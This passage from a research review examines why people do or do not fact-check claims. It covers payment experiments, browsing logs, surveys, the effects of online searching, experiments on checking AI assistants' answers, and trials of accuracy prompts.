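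The bonus had little room to increase checking, because participants could check at most nine of the 18 stories and unpaid participants already checked an average of 7.2. Still, paid participants left about two checks unused, even though a check took one click and they had to stay on each page for at least 15 seconds anyway. A check raised the chance of a correct answer from roughly 54% to 100%, so with a 20-cent bonus it was worth about nine cents on average. In a follow-up, Bodishtianu and colleagues raised the bonus to a dollar, which made a check worth about 46 cents, and again found no significant increase in checking.

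Some people may have saved checks for harder stories that never came, and others may have felt sure of their answers. Participants were about 22 percentage points less likely to check a story they had heard of before, and about 10 points less likely for each step up a scale of how easy the story seemed to judge. Yet their own judgements were not much more accurate for stories that were familiar or seemed easy. People were more likely to check stories they considered socially important or planned to discuss with family or friends, but not stories they planned to repost on social media.

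Bodishtianu and colleagues tested whether familiarity causes people to check less by inviting back people who had used the button without a bonus. The 111 who returned in early 2025 judged nine old stories and nine new ones. Having seen a story before reduced the chance of checking it by about 15 percentage points. Participants had received the correct answers at the end of the original experiment, so some may have skipped the button because they remembered them, though many had probably forgotten them after about 16 months.

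Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that their results support an explanation based on limited attention and contradict the theory that people check when information is valuable to them. The finding about money is evidence against that theory. But people who check only when they expect it to be worthwhile will also skip useful checks if they are overconfident, and familiar or easy-looking stories may have made participants overconfident.

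The button made checking unusually easy, so experiments in which people have to search for themselves are a harder test. In *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication* (Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii, 2026), 1,843 people judged statements about health and could verify them elsewhere. Paying them for accuracy did not increase their effort to check or their accuracy. People who put more effort into checking were more accurate, and this link was stronger for media professionals than for laypeople but inconsistent for medical professionals. Knowing how to search may therefore matter as well as knowing the subject.

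By contrast, *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2024) found that payment did increase searching. Each of 3,999 British participants rated the scientific validity of a single post from a little-known source, and could leave the page to search. Accuracy scores ran from 1 to 6, with random answers averaging 3.5. People averaged 3.87 without a bonus and 4.22 if their fee would double for judging the post correctly. The bonus also raised the share who reported using search strategies by four percentage points, though 85% of the people offered it reported using none of them. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) had also found that such a bonus increased searching.

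The extra searching probably explains little of the improvement. People who used the strategies scored 0.54 points higher, so four more users per hundred people would raise the average by only about 0.02 points, while the bonus raised it by 0.35. Paid participants who searched may also have searched more thoroughly, but most of the gain must have come from people who did not report searching. Telling participants that about seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly also raised accuracy, to 4.01, with no increase in searching.

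### What people will pay for a check

Instead of paying people to be accurate, researchers can ask what people would give up to find out whether a claim is true. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) notes that there is little research on demand for fact-checks compared with research on which claims fact-checkers choose.

*The Effect of Feedback on News-Verification Demand*, by Trujano-Ochoa and Gloria, describes a 2024 experiment in Mexico City in which 195 undergraduates judged whether 50 headlines were true, with 20 seconds for each. A correct answer earned ten pesos, about half a US dollar. For every headline, students also stated the most they would pay, from zero to five pesos, to learn whether it was true.

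The experimenters used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard way to encourage honest bids. In its usual form, a computer draws a random price, and participants buy at that price if their bid is at least as high. They may miss a worthwhile purchase if they bid too little or overpay if they bid too much, so their best bid is what the answer is worth to them.

A perfect check is worth the reward multiplied by the chance of being wrong without it, so someone guessing at random should pay up to five pesos. Students who received no feedback thought they were right about 57% of the time, which makes a check worth about 4.3 pesos to them, but they bid only 2.81 on average. They were actually right 62% of the time, so overconfidence does not explain their low bids. Some may have misunderstood the bidding method or been reluctant to pay for something they might not need.

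According to *Willingness to Verify News Headlines*, a paper on the Mexican research, the design held constant the reward, the reliability of the check and the overall share of false headlines. Students who cared only about the reward should therefore have based their bids only on how sure they were. But students bid about 0.21 pesos more for headlines they thought true than for those they thought false, even though they were about equally accurate on both. They also bid 0.14 pesos more for political headlines. These differences are small, but they suggest that students wanted some answers for reasons other than money.

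In *Fake News*, a larger study published as a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024) asked 2,413 Americans to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", an imaginary product that would protect them from harm caused by false news. Participants made this choice before and after judging 20 headlines. They judged an average of 12.45 correctly, though about 83% had described themselves as good or very good at identifying false news.

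Halfway through the headlines, the researchers told half the participants how many they had judged correctly. Those who learned they had done worse than they thought lowered their opinion of their ability and set aside more of the budget for misinformation insurance. Assenza and colleagues avoided the label "fact-checking service" because it might divide people politically, but this makes it harder to tell what participants thought they were buying. Hypothetical spending on insurance is also weak evidence that people would pay to check a particular story.

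In Mexico, telling students their own scores did not reliably change their bids. The result may differ from the American one because many of the Americans had overestimated their accuracy. The Mexican students had slightly underestimated theirs, so on average their scores gave them no new reason for doubt.

### Turning down a free check

Fact-checks can be unpopular even when they are free. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, offered Joe Biden voters a free weekly newsletter about his economic relief plan, with the three top stories from the liberal channel MSNBC. The researchers told some of these voters that they would check every story and flag inaccuracies. The analysis included more than 4,100 people who had passed an attention test.

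Of the people offered the newsletter without fact-checking, 49.7% signed up. Adding fact-checking raised sign-ups by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People still saw some use for fact-checking. Nearly 59% of those offered the unchecked newsletter expected at least one of its three stories to contain an error, and about 95% had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check them. Those offered the fact-checked newsletter also expected it to be more accurate than those offered the unchecked one did.

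The average combines opposite reactions. Fact-checking raised sign-ups by 4.5 points from 45% among moderate Democrats, but lowered them by 6.2 points from 59.7% among people who called themselves very liberal. When the stories came from the conservative channel Fox News, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 points from 34.3%, although only 558 people took part in that comparison. Chopra and colleagues think that strong partisans partly want news to confirm their beliefs, and that fact-checking news from their own side threatens that confirmation. They had not planned the comparison between moderate and very liberal people in advance, so it needs repeating.

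Effort cannot easily explain why very liberal people lost interest, because someone else would do the checking and readers could ignore the flags. Very liberal readers may not have wanted to find out that the stories were false, as with other claims they welcomed. An earlier study of about 15,000 Americans is consistent with this. *Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2019) found that learning that a news outlet makes false claims did not reduce people's demand for its news.

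### Why payment sometimes works

The experiments differ in where participants could have found the answer:

| Where the answer was | Study | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes in memory, from earlier news | Rathje and colleagues | Small gain in accuracy; partisan bias down about 30% |
| One click away | Bodishtianu and colleagues | No reliable change in checking or accuracy |
| On the web | Artemenko and colleagues | No increase in effort or accuracy |
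| On the web | Ronzani and colleagues | More accuracy; searching up 4 points |
| Out of reach for most people | Stein and colleagues | Partisan bias down 22% to 34% |

Payment reduced partisan bias about as much for the obscure research findings as for real headlines. If it worked mainly by getting people to use knowledge or search for it, it should have helped least with the obscure findings. Payment also made people more accurate. If claims that suited each side count equally, the percentages from Stein and colleagues imply that accuracy rose from about 57% to 61% with the ten-cent bonus and from about 56% to 59% with the $1.50 bonus. In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

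Payment may have led people to give less weight to what they wanted to be true, or to stop claiming beliefs they did not hold, since it could hardly have helped them remember findings they had never heard of. Either effect could also explain much of the improvement with headlines, where paid participants took only slightly longer. The reduction in partisan bias is therefore good evidence that motives affect people's answers, but weaker evidence that payment makes people check.

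Payment increased searching among the British participants, who could double their pay by judging one post correctly. In the experiment with the button, the bonus was only 20 cents, a fifteenth of the flat fee, and participants had 18 stories to judge. But the size of the bonus cannot fully explain the difference, since raising it to a dollar did not increase use of the button.

Overconfidence may explain more, since higher stakes give people little reason to check a claim that already seems certain. People used the button less when a story seemed familiar or easy, and participants in the Toulouse study wanted more protection after learning that they had overrated themselves. Researchers could test this by asking people how sure they are of each claim before offering a bonus at random. If confidence limits the effect of money, the bonus should increase checking mostly for claims people doubt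 and have little effect on claims they feel sure about, including those they are wrong about.

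## Platform records, browsing logs and surveys of everyday checking

People in the payment experiments knew that their task was to judge claims. Researchers have used platform records, browsing logs and surveys to find out how often people check claims without being asked to.

### Sharing links without opening them

In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the time, people who forwarded a link had not clicked on it first.

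According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the data came from Facebook's parent company, Meta, and covered links shared more than 100 times. The researchers sorted users into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, based on the pages they followed. They compared how often each group shared different kinds of links without clicking. Because the data were totals, the researchers could not follow one person from reading a headline to sharing it, or ask why that person shared it.

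Not clicking is only indirect evidence of not checking. Someone who didn't click may have read the article on the newspaper's own site, heard the story on the radio, left Facebook to look for other reports, or compared the headline with what they already knew. People can also click without checking, for example by opening a false article and believing every word.

The figure also leaves out everyone who decided not to share. Suppose 100 people see a false headline, 90 recognise from memory that it is false and scroll past, and the other ten share it unopened. Every share would then be made without a click, even though 90% of the readers had checked the claim successfully.

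Facebook users were more likely to share links without clicking on them when the content matched their own politics. They may have wanted such headlines to be true, or they may have found them more believable. Researchers cannot tell which from Facebook's records.

Meta's fact-checking partners had identified 2,969 of the links as false. Users shared these more than 41 million times without clicking. Conservatives made 77% of those shares and liberals made 14%. However, up to 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, and conservatives shared false links more often overall, so these figures do not show that conservatives were less careful with a given link.

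NJIT, the New Jersey university where one of Sundar's co-authors works, reports a total of about 80 billion shares without clicks over the four years. Links known to be false therefore accounted for only about one in 2,000 of these shares. The real proportion must be higher, since fact-checkers examine few links. But if most of the links were accurate, opening all of them would have taken a lot of effort to prevent relatively few errors.

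### Reading more than one source

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. In *Spotting Online News*, Khatiwada, Halko and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the browsing of 34 people in the United States. For about two weeks in 2022, a browser plug-in recorded the articles these people opened from 513 news publishers. The researchers counted it as lateral reading when someone used more than one news site and opened articles on a similar topic within five minutes of each other.

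Sixteen of the 34 people (47%) read laterally at some point. Only 20 of the 34 logged any news reading, so most of those who had the opportunity did so. But the figure does not measure how often someone who opened one article went on to compare it with another.

The measure can both overcount and undercount checking. Someone who follows an election closely may open two reports out of interest, without doubting either. The lateral readers logged an average of four news sessions, compared with one for the others, so they had more chances to meet the definition by accident. The measure would miss a person who looked something up on Wikipedia, on a phone, or an hour later.

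An earlier log study of 174 Americans, *Understanding Online News Behaviors* (2019), found that 61% of news sessions involved only one news site. People could therefore have compared news sites in at most 39% of sessions, and probably did so in fewer.

Khatiwada and colleagues also compared the logs with survey answers. In the survey, 23 of the 34 said they read online news at least once a day, but 14 people logged no news sessions. Reading on phones may explain part of the gap, because the plug-in worked only in Chrome on a computer. The comparison covered reading news rather than checking it, so it makes exaggeration about checking plausible but does not measure it.

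The researchers interviewed 15 of the participants. One said that she would compare how CNN, Fox and other channels portrayed a story. Another trusted her usual sources and had "never felt the need to verify" what they reported. Ten of the 15 knew about fact-checking websites, but only two mentioned using one, Snopes, and then only occasionally. Lack of awareness therefore cannot explain why most of the ten did not use these sites.

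### Where people say they would look

Newman, Ross Arguedas and colleagues (2025), in *Digital News Report 2025*, present a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, of about 97,000 people in 48 markets. It asked them to imagine coming across something important in the news online that they suspected was false. If they decided to check it, where would they usually go? They could choose several answers:

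| Where people would go | All | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| An official source | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Somebody they know and trust | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Comments from other users | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Wikipedia | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Social media or a video network | 14% | 21% | 12% |
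| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% |

Another 13% did not know where they would go. People with little formal education were more likely to give this answer, and 19% of them chose fact-checking websites, compared with 30% of highly educated people. People who don't know where to look may check less even if they are as willing as others to make the effort.

The Reuters Institute's chapter on these results, *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, cautions that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. The survey question also describes someone who already suspects a story and has decided to check it, so the answers don't show how often people become suspicious or decide that a check is worth the effort.

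The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the following year's edition, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%. A third of these users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those users. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that 44% of the chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts. These figures are again self-reported, and experiments give better evidence of whether users check a chatbot's answers.

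### When searching makes beliefs less accurate

A third of the people in the 2025 survey would use a search engine to check a suspect story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested whether this helps, in five experiments with Americans. They selected popular articles and had six professional fact-checkers rate them at about the time of publication, using the most common rating as the standard. Some experiments compared people who were asked to search with people who were not. Others had the same people judge an article before and after searching. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true:

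| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not reliable) |
| 3. Before and after, articles 3 to 6 months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Before and after, new articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not reliable) |
| 5. Separate groups, new articles, logged Google searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

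Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Your Own Research*, reports that 30% of people not asked to search in the first experiment believed the false articles, so searching raised this to about 36%. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

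When people judge an article twice, rereading it could make it seem truer even without a search, as in the illusory truth effect. Rereading cannot explain the results of the first and fifth experiments, which found the same increase when they compared separate groups.

Searching seems to have changed response bias more consistently than discernment. When Aslett and colleagues compared separate groups, belief in true articles rose slightly more than belief in false ones, but when the same people answered twice, it rose less. In all five experiments, people became more willing to answer "true".

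The search results people saw in the fifth experiment may explain why. A browser plug-in recorded the top ten Google results that people saw, and the researchers rated the news sites using reliability scores from the company NewsGuard. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Searching increased people's belief in false articles when at least a tenth of their results were unreliable, but it had no detectable effect in either direction when they saw only very reliable sites.

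The experiment did not randomly assign the quality of the results, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways. For example, they more often searched for the article's exact headline or web address. About 9% of queries were of this kind, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. This was partly because the search often found the original article, but the gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded it.

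Unreliable publishers often use distinctive phrases, and a search for such a phrase may find only other publishers who repeat the same story. Researchers call this a data void. One misleading article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". No searches for "famine" without "engineered" in front of it returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches with both words did.

Pasting a headline is about the easiest way to search, so this result partly supports the effort explanation. But people with less digital literacy were also more likely to do it, and they may not have known a better way. Pasted headlines and addresses were so rare that, based on these percentages, they made up only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site, and people had written the rest themselves.

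Searching does not always increase belief in falsehoods. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after the search. They already found the videos rather unconvincing, and perhaps searched for reasons to reject them. The same people gave both ratings, so some of the change could have come from answering twice.

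### Paying for a check that misleads

These results suggest that an unreliable check can do harm if the reader trusts it too much, whereas in the earlier calculation of what a check is worth, it was at worst useless.

Suppose a reader correctly estimates that a new story has a 40% chance of being true. Any error means a loss of 10 units, so rejecting the story without checking it has an expected loss of 4. The reader believes that a search gives the right verdict 80% of the time, which would reduce the expected loss to 2. If the effort of searching counts as a loss of 1 unit, the search seems worth doing.

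Now suppose that the search supports 80% of true stories but also 60% of false ones, because other unreliable sites have copied them. A reader who follows the search result will wrongly reject 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of such stories and wrongly accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The expected loss is 4.4 units, or 5.4 including the effort of searching. The reader would have done better to reject the story without searching, but can't tell, because the search seems to have settled the matter.

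The overall effect of searching also depends on what share of the stories people look up are false. In the first experiment by Aslett and colleagues, searching increased belief in true articles by 7.2 points and in false ones by 5.7. If believing a false article is as harmful as disbelieving a true one, searching would help as long as fewer than about 56% of the articles were false. Based on the estimates from the second experiment, the limit is only 23%. Most news is true, so searching about randomly chosen stories might do some good. But people are more likely to search when they are suspicious, and if their suspicions are better than chance, the stories they look up are more likely to be false.

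More effort therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more accurate beliefs, even when people want to be accurate. Getting people to search could make their beliefs less accurate if they don't also learn to search better, which is one reason to teach lateral reading.

### What each kind of evidence shows about effort

Logs cannot detect internal checking. If a reader sees the headline "Epidemics are harmless", remembers that this is false and scrolls on, the log looks the same as if they had not read it. Logs are more useful for external checking, because they record actions that people may forget or exaggerate. However, they measure clicks and time, not mental effort, so a minute spent carefully comparing a second article with the first looks the same as a minute spent on it while half watching television.

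Researchers can use surveys to ask about doubts and reasons, which browsing logs don't record. But people who accepted a false claim without noticing anything wrong cannot report that they failed to check it. In experiments such as those by Aslett and colleagues, researchers decide who is asked to search, so they can measure how searching affects beliefs, but not how often people would search unprompted or whether those who search on their own would choose the same stories and queries.

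The low rates of clicking and searching in everyday records therefore have at least three possible explanations. People may have no doubts, they may have doubts but decide that checking is not worth the effort, or they may settle the question from memory. Only the second fits the effort explanation directly. Researchers could distinguish between them by logging what people read, occasionally asking whether they believe a story they have just seen and how sure they are, and then recording whether they look any further. If effort is the main obstacle, many people should report doubts about stories that matter to them and still look no further. If they rarely report doubts about the false stories they accept, the problem is that they don't notice there is anything to check.

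## Experiments on checking answers from AI assistants

AI assistants usually give fluent, complete answers whether or not they are right, so the wording gives users little reason to doubt an answer. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they have little knowledge to check the answer against. They therefore have to do most of their checking against outside sources, and the interface largely determines how much effort that takes. Checking is quicker, for example, when an answer links to the relevant paragraph rather than to a long report. Researchers can vary this effort while keeping the answer the same. If effort is the main obstacle, people should catch more errors when checking is easier.

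### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to errors by AI systems. It distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which people can try and fail to do. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

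Suppose an airline's chatbot tells customers that they can claim a refund within 90 days. One customer may doubt this but book anyway, because finding the policy is tedious. Another may look up the policy out of habit rather than doubt, and misread it. Someone who distrusts all chatbots may ignore the answer without checking, even if it is right.

Studies covered by the review suggest that the three do not always occur together. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims it had generated. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded 77 people working with an assistant that sometimes gave false information, and found that those who relied on it most sometimes hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it.

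Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured scepticism or verification. They are therefore hard to use to test the effort explanation, which mainly concerns whether people who doubt an answer go on to check it.

### A chatbot with a search button

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded checking directly, using a browser extension that logged the pages participants opened. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered the mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat. Participants could click a button to open Google results for the question, or use any other website or chatbot. They earned ten pence for each correct answer.

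Participants still relied heavily on the chatbot. Their odds of answering correctly were almost eight times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. The estimates imply that a typical participant answering a typical question would be right about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right, but only about 25% of the time when it was wrong, which is about as often as someone guessing among the four options.

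Whether people checked depended more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong, presumably because they could not tell that it was. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. This fits the value-of-checking calculation, since a check seems worth less to someone who expects the answer to be right. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so finding errors by checking may have lowered the trust people reported.

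Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answers were common in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more tools than they usually did. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of people who use several AI tools.

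Some participants used a chatbot with a warmer style, which began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They were about as likely as the others to check its answers, but their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high. This suggests that a chatbot's style can change how much people rely on it without changing how likely they are to check it, although the warm chatbot did not reliably reduce accuracy. The sample may be unusual, because most people who started the study left when asked to install the browser extension.

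Pyae (2026), *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, and found no such link between trust and checking. Of the respondents, 67% agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it, but agreement was almost uncorrelated with trust (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Perhaps frequent users, who in this sample were mostly science and technology students, check out of habit. But the survey measured trust and checking with one question each and, unlike the browsing records, relied on people's own reports.

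### A source, passages or an explanation

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed a cost-benefit account of overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers from an AI. On their account, an explanation of the AI's answer reduces overreliance if it makes the answer easier to check.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three aids to checking. They showed 162 people tables of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three conservation articles. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third saw an explanation by an AI.

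| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If *b* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, the share of correct judgements minus the share of answers accepted equals 0.6*b* − 0.3. The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70% without catching any errors, because 70% of the answers were right.

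The AI explanation led people to miss errors, especially in answers that listed or summarised several points. Irons and colleagues suggest that this may be because people avoid effort and accept the AI's answer when it is hard to check. They present this as tentative, because they had not planned to compare simple and complex answers.

Other features of the experiment make effort avoidance a less convincing account of the results. Checking took the most effort for people with the full article, yet they accepted about the right share of answers. People who saw the explanation could not open the article, so they had little else to check the answer against. The researchers also told them that a different AI would assess whether the answer was right, but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It was therefore reasonable for them to believe the explanation. The analysis also left out articles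 for which participants had barely used the aid, so it provides little evidence about people's willingness to check at all.

A larger experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues in 2025 also found that explanations made people rely more on an assistant's answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. This refines the cost-benefit account, because an aid can save effort by giving people either evidence or a verdict that may be wrong. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out that users still cannot verify information missing from both the evidence and their own knowledge.

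### Problems that users could solve themselves

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) asked people seven questions from a version of the cognitive reflection test, the source of the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could check answers to these questions by thinking. They could also consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

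In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, participants without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had one got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the questions, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

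The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all the questions. If that drop came only from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, its wrong answers changed a right answer to a wrong one on about 27% of those questions.

The second experiment limited some people to 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot on 50% of questions, compared with 54% for the others, and followed wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%). Under the effort explanation, one might expect hurried people to rely on the chatbot more, but consulting it also takes time, so the deadline may have discouraged both chatbot use and thinking.

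In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were not merely more suspicious of the chatbot. This is good evidence that some people accept wrong answers they could have caught. But everyone who was paid also received feedback, so it is unclear whether they tried harder because of the money or because they had learned that the chatbot made mistakes.

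### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Payment alone had less effect in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined:

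| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: advice on request | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Experiment 3: advice on request, reminders of the money | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Experiment 4: advice shown automatically, reminders of the money | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money made people ask for advice slightly less often in the second experiment, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. It also raised the accuracy of people with access to AI from 10% to 17%, but people without AI or money had been right 28% of the time.

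People's confidence largely explains why they kept answering. When they had AI advice and money was at stake, they rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that rating is read as a probability, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per question by answering, but they lost about six cents. Answering made sense given their confidence, and their mistake was believing that the advice was reliable. The effort of checking explains little, since declining to answer took no effort and the task did not involve looking elsewhere.

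The advice was also far worse than people would normally get, because the researchers deliberately chose a weak model. The stronger models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Yazan and colleagues also found that current models could answer most of the questions they had first hoped to use. As assistants improve, users have less reason to check each answer, but they also get less practice at noticing the errors that remain.

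### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance of an answer and prompts people to reason about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and planned pauses. An AI assistant could delay its answer or ask for the user's own judgement first. In principle, this could help even people who have no doubts, because they don't have to decide that a check is worthwhile.

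In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing functions could reduce people's overreliance on an AI's suggestions when they made decisions about nutrition. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. People may therefore avoid such features or turn them off when they can.

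Asking users to judge before they see the chatbot's answer should also help mainly when they know something relevant, as in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues on judging truth early. Someone who has never heard of the Champawat tigress would gain little from guessing first.

In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from images. Some of the advice only implied the answer, so users had to work it out. Other versions carried a disclaimer or highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

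General warnings are easier to add, but the evidence for them is weak. In an experiment with medical students, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues had more success by telling people which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. Across three tasks, this helped people notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A specific warning gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others, so they can put their effort into checking those most likely to be wrong.

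## Trials of prompts, pauses and search tips

Someone has to find a specific error before anyone can warn people about it. Facebook users posted 1.7 million pieces of content a minute in 2022, according to Lin and Pennycook's *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), so fact-checkers can examine only a tiny part of it. Many researchers have therefore tested help that applies to any claim and requires little effort from the user, such as a reminder to think about accuracy, a pause before sharing, or advice on how to search. Others have studied how to write corrections that people will believe and remember.

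These interventions help with different steps of a check, so the effort explanation makes a different prediction about each:

| Intervention | What it changes | What to expect if effort is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about accuracy | Whether people ask if a claim is true | Works for falsehoods people can easily reject, and wears off when their attention moves on |
| Pause before sharing | How long people spend on the claim | Helps people who already have a doubt, but not those who feel sure |
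| Search tips | How easily people find a reliable answer | Works best for people who care about the answer |
| Correction | Supplies the answer, so people need almost no effort | Works unless people like the false claim or distrust the source |

### Reminders to think about accuracy

In a typical experiment on accuracy prompts, people rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline and then say which other headlines they would share. The prompt gives them no information about those other headlines. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that the prompt should help if people share false news because they forget to consider accuracy, but not if they know that a story is false and share it anyway, for example to cause trouble.

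Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 experiments on such prompts that their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The table shows how willing people were to share headlines, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 34.1 | 39.6 | 5.5 |
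| Accuracy prompt | 30.9 | 40.4 | 9.5 |

Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and did not reliably affect willingness to share true ones. Pennycook and Rand estimate that discernment in sharing rose by 72%, a large figure mainly because people had barely distinguished true headlines from false ones to begin with.

The prompts had the largest effect on headlines that other people had rated as implausible. Across headlines, the correlation between perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt was 0.77. One would expect this if a reminder leads people to use a judgement they can already make easily. Prompts therefore do little about false stories that seem believable. More reflective and more attentive participants benefited more, so the people who most need help may benefit least.

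The analysis included all of the group's relevant experiments, so it did not leave out unpublished failures. But the same researchers ran every experiment, and they measured what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared.

A different team repeated one of the group's experiments, which used headlines about COVID-19, and found weaker evidence for the prompt. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, 2021) reports that the prompt made no detectable difference among the first 701 participants (p = .67). As planned, the team then recruited 882 more, and the full sample showed a small effect (p = .017). The standardised difference between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it, compared with 0.05 and 0.14 in the original experiment.

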